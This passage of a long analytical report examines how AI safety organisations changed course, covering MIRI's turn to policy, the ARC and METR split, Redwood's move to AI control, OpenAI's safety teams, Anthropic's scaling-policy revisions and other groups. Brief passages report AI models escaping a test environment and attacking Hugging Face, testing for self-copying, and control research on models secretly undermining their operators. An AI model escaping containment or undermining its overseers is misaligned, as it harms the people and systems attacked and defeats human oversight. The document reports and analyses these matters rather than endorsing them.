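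Other readers asked what a pause would be for. A halt helps only if people use the extra time, and alignment research seems the obvious use. Bourgon's update says that MIRI would continue to support some research, and a colleague, Rob Bensinger, later said MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable during a pause. But Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people. A critic pointed out that those people would presumably want as much earlier work to build on as possible.

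MIRI could also lose credibility and its audience if alignment research appears to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress is real, because it built its message on the difficulty of alignment. MIRI's staff accepted this risk. They said they emphasize the difficulty because they believe it is real, and that people should trust them less if they turn out to be wrong.

### New staff for new work

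MIRI had recruited mathematicians and engineers, but its new strategy needed people who could write for the public and brief officials. One supporter of the change called this its big organizational challenge, and MIRI responded mostly by changing its staff. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive at the time of the shift, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The institute set up a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as how governments could monitor the computing power that an AI project uses. MIRI (2025) reported that the communications team had about seven full-time members by December 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. In *MIRI Newsletter 124*, Stewart (2025) introduced two new colleagues, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council and a data scientist.

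MIRI decided on the change in 2023, but building the teams took time, and its first large product, the book, came out in September 2025. Roko, a forum user, noticed that the institute had about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022 and 11 people on its payroll, and asked publicly what it was doing. A member of the communications team answered that 2024 had looked quiet largely because MIRI was making the shift. When MIRI posted its year-end update, another reader observed that it contained almost nothing about what the institute had done that year.

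MIRI's legal status did not change when its strategy did. As an American charity, it may do only limited lobbying, so it leaves some of the political work to organizations with a different status. A group founded to campaign could have chosen a legal form that allows more lobbying.

### The Agent Foundations team

The Agent Foundations team outlived the engineering program that displaced it in 2017, and it stayed the same size for years. It left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally "sponsored" the team, had become steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would give significant results in the time available. The leadership considered asking the team to work on something else, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship with restricted funding, an arrangement MIRI already had with the forecasting project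 AI Impacts. The leadership decided instead to part with the team, praising its work and thanking its members. It did not explain publicly why it had rejected fiscal sponsorship.

Sponsorship would have saved the field effort, since the team could have raised its own money without first building an organization. Several readers were surprised that an institute hoping for a long pause did not want to host research that would need one. Bensinger replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally considered its existence a net benefit.

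There was also a reasonable case for the decision. One outsider drafted an open letter against it but never published the letter after talking to the team. This person now thought the researchers would be better off in an independent organization, which could raise money and set its agenda without answering to leaders who had lost faith in the work. It might also attract funders who supported the mathematics but not MIRI's politics. Inside MIRI or outside it, the team would have needed a leader, and its members had not agreed on one or on a common agenda.

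The members did not get such a body quickly. In August 2024 Demski had been unemployed for just over a month, had no secured funding and had opened a page for monthly donations. Dealing with the decision about the team, and later looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. A small network set up for several former members applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a grant and received relatively little. Others had to apply for funding individually.

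In 2026 Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen formed a new Agent Foundations team at Resolution, which intends to recruit experienced researchers first and junior ones later. Resolution is much larger than anything the team could have built in 2024. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names that foundation as its only initial funder, so the theory has moved from an institute whose leaders had stopped believing in it to one that depends on a single grant. Gillen worried that a group automating alignment research might help to improve AI generally, and says that joining Resolution does not mean endorsing all of its other work.

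The gap therefore lasted roughly two years. The people and papers were still there afterward, and five researchers were still willing to resume. It's harder to know what they would have found in the meantime, or which younger researchers never took up the subject because no institution was hiring.

### Paying for the change

MIRI's general funds paid for the pivot:

| Year | Spending | Funds at the end of the year |
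|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019–2023 | |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019–2023 | about $20 million in total assets |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million in reserves (projected) |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million (projected) | $10 million in reserves, before that year's donations |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle estimate) | |

Much of this money came from donors who had supported MIRI as a research institute. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years, and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave several million dollars in 2021. The 2020 and 2021 support, together with lower spending, allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. Money given in 2019 for research on the mathematics of agents may later have paid for a press campaign.

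This was less bad than it sounds. Open Philanthropy made its grants as general support, and donors give unrestricted money because they trust the organization's judgement. Buterin's gift came after Soares had publicly given up on the main research program. The stronger complaint is that MIRI went six years without a fundraiser, and during that time did not have to ask its donors whether they agreed. MIRI knew this, and at the end of 2024 it invited donations partly to learn who would support the new strategy.

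In December 2025, MIRI asked for $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individuals gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it, for a total of $3.4 million. MIRI counted about 350 donors. The 155 who had given before supplied 62 percent of the money, and 195 new donors supplied the rest.

The result reassured MIRI, which called it the strongest fundraiser in its history. It is weaker evidence that the old donors approved. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,872 lifetime contributors, so the returning donors were about 3 percent of them. Many of the others must have stopped giving for reasons unrelated to strategy, over two decades and several changes of agenda. Some past donors' giving also depended on cryptocurrency prices, which had been falling that autumn.

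Two large gifts then settled the matter. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. With the fundraiser, that made $16.3 million. Using the middle estimate of $8 million for annual spending, the runway from the end of 2025 would have been:

without the two gifts: ($10.0 million + $3.4 million) ÷ $8 million ≈ 1.7 years

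with them: ($10.0 million + $16.3 million) ÷ $8 million ≈ 3.3 years

MIRI aims to hold two years of funding, and the ordinary fundraiser would have left it short. Moskovitz supplied 61 percent of the new money. Some 350 people gave, but by the measure used for the field as a whole, the money was as concentrated as if it had come from about 2.4 equal funders. The gift also bears on why the Center for AI Policy could not raise money a year earlier. Whatever made donors hesitate then, Moskovitz was willing in 2026 to give $10 million to a group that calls for a worldwide halt.

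### What the new strategy has produced

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Public figures as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. MIRI did not expect to make money from it.

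The governance team has drafted an annotated treaty for a halt, and a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2026 accepted six of its papers. Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily AI news service that also covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content. MIRI expected this to surprise longtime readers, and explained that it hopes to interest people who have never thought about extinction. If the general news crowded out the warnings, that explanation would no longer hold and MIRI would have started to drift.

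It is much harder to tell whether any of this has made a halt more likely. MIRI can count interviews, sales and invitations, but these measure attention. It has mentioned one before-and-after survey, of people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard, but people who choose to attend such a talk are a poor guide to the public. In its 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and that it wanted to hire someone to find out which arguments work.

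In November 2026 MIRI launched its newest campaign, a video advertisement about superintelligence that it planned to show in cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objected that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction would be bad. Another reader thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the basic idea. An inexpensive audience test could settle this disagreement, but nobody could run a comparable test of MIRI's Agent Foundations research.

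Some potential donors have asked MIRI for a list of projects with costs and outcomes. An employee replied that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should probably give elsewhere. This is a coherent way to run an institute and probably makes changing course easier, but it also means outsiders must take the reasons for each change largely on trust.

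### Splitting an organization in two

ARC, another Berkeley nonprofit, faced a similar mismatch and split in two. One team worked on mathematical theory, and another, led by Beth Barnes, tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves to new computers. The testing team examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and later that year it left ARC and became a separate nonprofit, METR. The theory team kept ARC's name and original agenda.

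ARC's testing and theory work had little in common beyond their purpose. Testing needs engineers, computing power and access to companies' unreleased models, and it has to keep up with each new release, while theory needs a few mathematicians and a long uninterrupted period. A single leader would have had to choose between them every time the organization hired. ARC later also changed its executive director, without putting the testing work at risk.

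A split avoids most of the problems that MIRI's pivot caused. Neither team had to learn a new kind of work or abandon its agenda, and donors could choose which kind of work to support. METR also gained a clearer identity as a tester, which matters to companies and governments that must trust its results.

MIRI could not have just copied METR's split from ARC. METR left with a leader, a growing staff and a service that outsiders were asking for. The Agent Foundations team had none of these, and its members did not agree on a structure even after several people offered to help. MIRI's situation was also reversed, because its leaders and money were on the side of the new work. The fiscal sponsorship that MIRI considered is a fairer comparison. It might have worked as a slow split by giving the team a year or two to find a leader and its own donors. ARC had effectively given its testing team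 that kind of time.

### Replacing the program and keeping the organization

Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, changed its research agenda but remained a research organization. It began in 2021 with a project on adversarial training, in which people and programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave and the developers then train the model on those failures. Redwood wanted a system so reliable that nobody could find a case where it described someone getting injured. In a 2022 retrospective, it acknowledged that it had not reached that level and that its earlier account had been too positive.

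Redwood next put much of its effort into interpretability, which means working out what a trained network is doing from its internal workings. In 2023 it moved to what it calls AI control, which studies how a company can use a powerful model safely even if the model is secretly trying to undermine it, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check the powerful model's work. Redwood's leaders had come to doubt that interpretability would explain models well enough, soon enough, for anyone to rely on it. They argued that control was more tractable because it does not require solving alignment first.

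Redwood's change was less disruptive than MIRI's because most of the old skills were still useful. A researcher who has spent a year trying to make a language model misbehave already knows much of what control research requires. Funders who had supported experiments on language models were still funding such experiments. Redwood kept its mission and continued to publish research. The change also left a smaller gap in the field, because many other groups were working on interpretability when Redwood cut back, while hardly anyone outside MIRI was working on Agent Foundations.

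Changing research agendas makes sense only while an organization believes that some research will work in time. Redwood's leaders concluded that they had the wrong research program. MIRI's leaders reached the same conclusion in 2017 and again in 2020, but by 2023 they doubted that any program would succeed. Changing topics again would then have been dishonest, though easier for the staff and probably for many donors.

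### Evidence or pressure

An organization's stated reasons for changing its agenda are a poor guide to whether it changed its mind or ran out of money, because it can write a persuasive announcement in either case. Its finances are a better place to start. When MIRI began to turn towards policy, its total assets were nearly four times its annual spending, and even if some of them were tied up, no funder was in a position to hurry it. If an organization with four months of runway announces a new agenda just after a large funder has asked for proposals on that subject, it may be sincere, but outsiders would be right to doubt it.

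Financial incentives also matter when judging a pivot. A pivot is less convincing when it takes an organization towards the largest available grants, though it can still be right. In 2024 MIRI did not know whether its previous donors would fund its new work and thought it might have to scale back its ambitions. It had also chosen a cause that AI companies were unlikely to welcome. Public attention is another kind of pressure, and MIRI turned to communications in the year when reporters and senators started calling. Its leaders treat that attention as the evidence that made them change. The facts also fit the less flattering explanation that MIRI was responding to pressure, and its reserves alone cannot rule that out.

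The order of events is harder to fake. In December 2020, Soares admitted that MIRI's research program had largely failed, about three years before MIRI announced its replacement. Redwood also published the shortcomings of its first project before it moved to control. When an organization first reports the faults of its old agenda in the document that introduces the new one, readers have less reason to think it recognized those faults before choosing the new agenda.

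Disagreement inside the organization is useful for the same reason. MIRI printed Thiergart's objection beneath the strategy it criticized, which let donors see that an informed colleague had weighed the same facts differently. Leaders acting under pressure have more reason to present a united front. The Agent Foundations team is a less favorable case. It ended because two senior people had become less hopeful and judged that this type of theory would come too late. Their judgement may have been good, but the team depended on them as a young organization depends on its founder, and the outcome might have been the same whatever the team produced.

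An organization that has changed course because of evidence should be able to say what evidence would make it change again. Christiano set a period of six to twelve months for judging whether ARC's current bet was failing. MIRI's leaders judged their own research in 2020, but MIRI's strategy update gives no date or result by which they would judge the campaign for a halt in the same way.

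## Mission drift in companies that do safety research

MIRI could give up most of its research because it had enough reserves to cover years of spending and no owners or customers to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers, investors and rivals, and they employ a large share of the people who study AI safety. Both began with a stated mission to make advanced AI go well, and critics accuse both of drifting from it.

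### How selling a product can change a mission

Paying customers can change an organization's priorities without anyone deciding to change its mission. When a customer wants a faster model, managers soon hear the complaint, and a lost sale appears in the next accounts. A study of how a future model might deceive its operators has no customer, so managers can postpone it without any visible loss. Grimes and colleagues argue that organizations turn their attention to whatever brings in money. A reinsurer that paid for some of the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had this effect only for a while, but a company needs customers for as long as it exists.

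Revenue also affects which kind of safety work a company does. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or insult their clients, so a company has good reason to hire people to prevent those problems. It can then truthfully report that its safety staff has grown, even if fewer of them study catastrophic risks.

Competitors' release schedules influence how long a company tests its own models. A company may want three more months to test a model but expect a rival to release a similar one in a month. If it waited, it would lose customers, and the public would use the rival's model anyway. Every competing company can reason this way and be right about the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower schedule.

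A company that grows quickly also hires people who come for other reasons. In an invented example, 150 of a company's first 200 staff joined because they worried about AI. It then hires 4,800 more, of whom one in ten shares that worry:

(150 + 480) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 13 percent

Anthropic has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees. It has four times as many worried staff as before, but their share has fallen from 75 to 13 percent. Former staff told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

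*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two Bolivian companies that made small loans to poor people on commercial terms. BancoSol hired experienced bankers alongside people with a background in social work, and the two groups fell into a long conflict. Caja Los Andes hired graduates with hardly any work experience, trained them in its own methods and avoided most of this conflict. An AI company racing its competitors can't easily copy Los Andes, because it needs experienced engineers immediately.

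Companies also tend to weaken promises gradually. They narrow a definition, add an exception in a footnote or turn a requirement into a goal, and they can give staff an acceptable reason for each edit. People who dislike the overall result have no single decision to oppose. Some of them leave, leaving fewer people to resist the next edit.

Mission drift is not inevitable. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, found that the average loan had not grown across the industry over eleven years, although critics of commercial microfinance had expected lenders to abandon poor borrowers for richer ones, who take larger and more profitable loans. Larger loans were associated with higher profits per loan, as the critics feared, but also with higher costs, and lenders that cut their costs could keep serving the poor. Commercial and social aims can also coincide in AI. Reinforcement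 learning from human feedback came out of safety research and made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so companies funded it generously. They do not have this incentive to fund safety research that customers will never notice.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over the four years.

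The promise was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI's supply of computing power was growing fast and the team's portion was fixed. If the supply tripled, full delivery would have given the team about 7 percent of the total (20 ÷ 3). Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to delivering the 20 percent.

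Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported. He had just lost a long argument over resources, which may have biased his account, but it agrees with Fortune's.

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety work several times:

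| Team | Task | End | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI more intelligent than people | May 2024 | Divided among research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | October 2024 | Staff moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
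| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | July 2026, disputed | Senior staff in existing teams took over each subject |

The four cases differ in seriousness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's task was to promote the mission rather than make models safer, so disbanding it probably ended little research.

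A few weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and adds the company's reply that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all answer to one head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether specialists in separate groups with a common boss are still a team.

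There is a reasonable case for dividing a safety team among a company's other teams. Product teams can ignore a separate safety team's reports, but a biologist in the group that trains a model can object before a decision is made. However, outsiders can count the staff of a named team and question its leader. Once a company has divided the team, only management knows how many people still do the work.

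Disbanding teams also does not prove that a company does less safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The index came out in July 2026, before the reported change to the Preparedness team could have had much effect, so the ranking reflects work done while the team certainly existed.

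John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led alignment research, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left that November, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar left in the summer of 2026, one of several senior departures in a few weeks. Senior staff at AI companies change jobs often and for many reasons, so a departure is weak evidence of mission drift unless the person explains it, as Leike did.

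### OpenAI's restructuring and its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed far more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. In October 2025 it removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

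The Foundation has more power than its 26 percent stake suggests, because it still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, also attached conditions. One requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. These protections depend on people being willing to use them, and in Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting a company's public purpose.

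Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, noted that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. This is weaker evidence of mission drift than it sounds, because the word appeared in the version on OpenAI's tax filings, while the charter it published in 2018 already stated the mission without it, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The filings also lost a phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, and that change matches what happened to the organization.

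Whether OpenAI has drifted depends on which of its statements counts as its mission. If the mission is to benefit humanity, almost any product could serve it, so the test would almost never detect drift. If the mission included freedom from the need for profit, OpenAI gave that up publicly, so it became a new organization under the old name rather than drifting. The test gives its clearest result on the computing power for Superalignment. OpenAI announced a specific goal, apparently did not pursue it and never announced a change. If Fortune's sources were right, its safety research drifted in 2023 and 2024.

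Military work is another possible example of mission drift. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy without announcing the change, which the news site The Intercept noticed. According to the Future of Life Institute, several other companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gradually reversed similar bans between 2024 and 2026. Breaking or dropping a usage rule is not mission drift by itself, because the rule limits what customers may do and doesn't set the company's mission. But a company that drops such limits one by one may end up working towards a different goal.

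### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they believed that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They planned to build strong models, study them, and show rivals that a careful company could succeed. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top".

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not meet the requirements in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which covered training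 new models as well as releasing them.

Version 3.0 of the policy, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments, especially the US government, had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organization RAND had judged that nobody could yet defend a model against the most capable state hackers without help from national security agencies.

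Uncertainty about thresholds is the weakest of the three reasons for dropping a pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic had done when it applied stricter safeguards to models it was unsure about. Uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, as Anthropic says, but it didn't stop Anthropic from following its own rule.

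The argument against acting alone is stronger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops, customers and researchers may go to careless ones, and it loses its influence over what happens next. But competitors were also racing when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped the pledge before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep.

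Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, a choice that deserves some credit because outsiders might not have noticed. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a plan with goals and grade itself on them, report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and use outside reviewers in some circumstances. Outsiders therefore learn more about the risks than before, but Anthropic is no longer bound to stop because of them.

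Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the exchange is a bad one. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He also objects that nothing in the new policy blocks the release of an unsafe model, and that Anthropic promises to hold back only if it is in the lead.

If several companies adopt that condition, it requires a pause only when one of them is far ahead and can pause with little to lose. When three companies are level, none is clearly in the lead, so none has to stop, even though a close race is when each is most tempted to skip precautions. The condition would work better if the companies could agree on who was ahead, or agreed to stop together.

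### Has Anthropic drifted?

Anthropic published the new policy and explained it, so the February decision was not mission drift. To that extent, *The MisAnthropic Statement* was unfair when it later accused the company of having "quietly weakened" its pledges. But the word "pause" does not appear in Anthropic's announcement, which describes restructuring the policy and making commitments more realistic. A reader who didn't know the old version could have read the whole post without learning what the company had given up.

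The longer history is harder to judge. Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months, and for several it also published copies with the changes marked. In version 2, Anthropic already reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a less careful rival reached the same danger first. Version 2.2, published in May 2025, narrowed the kinds of insider that the company's security had to withstand, in the same month that Anthropic first applied its stricter standard. The 2026 decision extended what had started as an exception. Each revision was public, but few people read eight versions of a policy, and nobody announced their overall direction.

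Some early supporters also came to believe that Anthropic would stay behind the most advanced companies rather than push the technology forward. It now competes with them to build the strongest models. Anthropic never published such a promise, so outsiders can't establish whether it changed its goal or the supporters misunderstood it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an openly one-sided critique, argues that founding a safety-first competitor shortened the time available to make AI safe by more than any later safety work could make up for. If that is right, the harm came from Anthropic's original plan rather than from drift. Similarly, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist thinks Anthropic's safety policy always fell short because it focused on future catastrophes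 and neglected present harms.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labeling it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor. The refusal is evidence against mission drift, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in.

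On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and says the company is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI systems while warning about them. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*. The signers include Nate Soares of MIRI, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution and Nobel laureates.

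The number and fame of the signatories are weaker evidence of drift than they seem. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that some of them want AI built as fast as possible. Those signatories are unlikely to regret that Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause. They and the safety researchers both dislike the company's claim to be the responsible one, which is an objection to its reputation and power. Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision and was showing that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

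The center also charged that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The best evidence is a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's public proposals into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill asks for less than the ideal, but thinks this one started from terms too weak to serve as a template.

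The leaked bill matters to the test because Anthropic had shown it only to a few congressional offices. Published policies are the wrong place to look for unannounced change. Private lobbying, the allocation of computing power and the number of researchers on each problem are better places, but outsiders rarely see them. *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the related complaint that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is too weak and too opaque to resist investors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust elects some of its directors. On the available evidence, Anthropic belongs under "possible drift", though by Grimes and colleagues' definition, which depends on what outsiders perceive, it has already drifted.

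### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces. In one experiment, programmers worked on the same task one after another, for ten minutes each, and left notes for the next person. Ought hoped to learn how people could supervise AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow in full. If many small steps add up to a good answer, people can check the steps.

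Ought built Elicit on this idea. The product uses language models to help researchers find and summarize scientific papers. In September 2023 Ought moved Elicit into a new public benefit corporation. Investors put $9 million into the new company, and the people who had built Elicit joined it. Ought appears to have done little since, so the move came close to what Searing calls reincarnation.

Ought announced that it was spinning out Elicit, and the new company continued the same product with the stated aim of improving reasoning, so the spin-out was not drift. Whether Elicit has drifted since then is less clear. It sells tools that search millions of papers, screen them for systematic reviews (which gather all the studies on one question) and extract their results into tables. Its paying customers include drug companies and other research organizations, which need accurate answers with a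 source for each claim.

Elicit shows the source passage for every figure it extracts so that a person can check it, and a defender could say that this is still what Ought set out to do. But checking a figure against a paper is much easier than supervising an AI system that plans its own research, and customers have no reason to pay for progress on the harder problem. Elicit's published evaluations mostly concern how accurately its product screens papers and extracts data. To show that it still pursues Ought's original aim, the company would need to test its method on problems where the user can't look up the answer. Without such work, Elicit has become a useful scientific tool with a safety argument attached, which is a smaller and more honorable change than most of those that critics call mission drift.

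### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a company in London in March 2022. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had already released some of the largest open language models of the time. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, to work on controlling advanced AI. Its first research included interpretability and the theory of how language models behave, and it sold a transcription service.

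About a year after its founding, Conjecture turned to what it called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build AI systems from parts that reason in human-like steps, so that people could check how a system reached its answer and predict what it could not do. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they worked on the engine. Some researchers in the field judged the company's early work poor and thought the new plan extremely difficult.

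This was a pivot, since Conjecture announced the new method and kept its mission. It also argued that the method suited customers, who want predictable software. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertised a programming tool that lets users review every step of an automated task, and sought partners for it. The company's commercial and safety aims were more compatible than those of a company that sells the largest possible model.

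The plan doesn't seem to have succeeded commercially. The newest article on Conjecture's history page dates from December 2024. Leahy, its best-known founder, stopped leading the company in 2026, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists him as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, had also worked at Conjecture. No public statement shows that Conjecture has closed, but it may be what Searing calls a zombie. Leahy gave up the product for politics, as MIRI's leaders gave up research, rather than letting investors pull him towards products.

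### Safety researchers in one company

One researcher estimated in 2026 that Anthropic employed a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from the largest share in 2024. The estimate is a personal impression, and others objected that many safety groups have no connection to Anthropic. It is much more plausible for technical research on language models than for policy or public advocacy, where most of the work happens outside Anthropic.

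If the estimate is roughly right, a mistake by one company's management could misdirect much of the field. Company leaders can also influence which research topics become popular. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has partly blamed the surge of interest in interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the funders close to them, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Future donations may also depend on Anthropic, because many of the field's prospective donors hold its shares.

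Employers also limit what researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. People then avoided projects that they expected the reviewers to block. Outsiders are less likely to find out about a study that was never started than about a suppressed paper, which somebody may leak.

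One argument for doing safety research inside a company is that no university or nonprofit could afford to train one of the strongest models in 2025, which took more than 100,000 specialized chips and a large team of engineers. Some worrying behaviours appear only in large models, so a researcher who studies small ones may miss them. Companies also keep some results private, so an outsider can spend a year rediscovering what an employee could have looked up.

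Companies can also put safety research into use. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish such frameworks. A nonprofit publishing the same policy would have had no model to apply it to. The laws require less than Anthropic's original pledge did, since a company can satisfy them by describing its safeguards.

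The argument that safety researchers must work at AI companies to get access to models is weaker for some kinds of research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry, but some company employees report having little more access than academics. ARC's theorists don't need unreleased models. METR's testers do, but companies can grant them access without employing them. Redwood developed AI control as an independent nonprofit, and companies can use its methods on their own models.

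Access matters for research on the newest systems, and researchers who do this work depend on management for it. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued similar work, and Schulman followed in August. The research continued because a rival wanted it, and Anthropic gained more of the field's best-known people.

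## Safety institutes whose governments change their task

Britain and the United States each announced an institute for testing advanced AI models in November 2023. By mid-2025, new governments had renamed both and changed their tasks, although neither had run out of money.

### Steady money, movable tasks

Staff at a government institute have little reason to worry about running out of money, because a ministry won't go bankrupt. A minister who cut the funding would have to defend the decision in public, and the saving would hardly be worth the argument. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, only a little more than MIRI plans to spend.

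A government can change its safety institute's task much more easily than a charity can change its own. A charity's trustees have to vote for a new direction and then persuade donors to fund it, whereas a minister can announce one in a speech, and staff must either do the new work or leave. Ministers are also replaced often. The British institute answered to three technology secretaries in its first two years, and each could have given it a different task.

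### Britain drops "safety"

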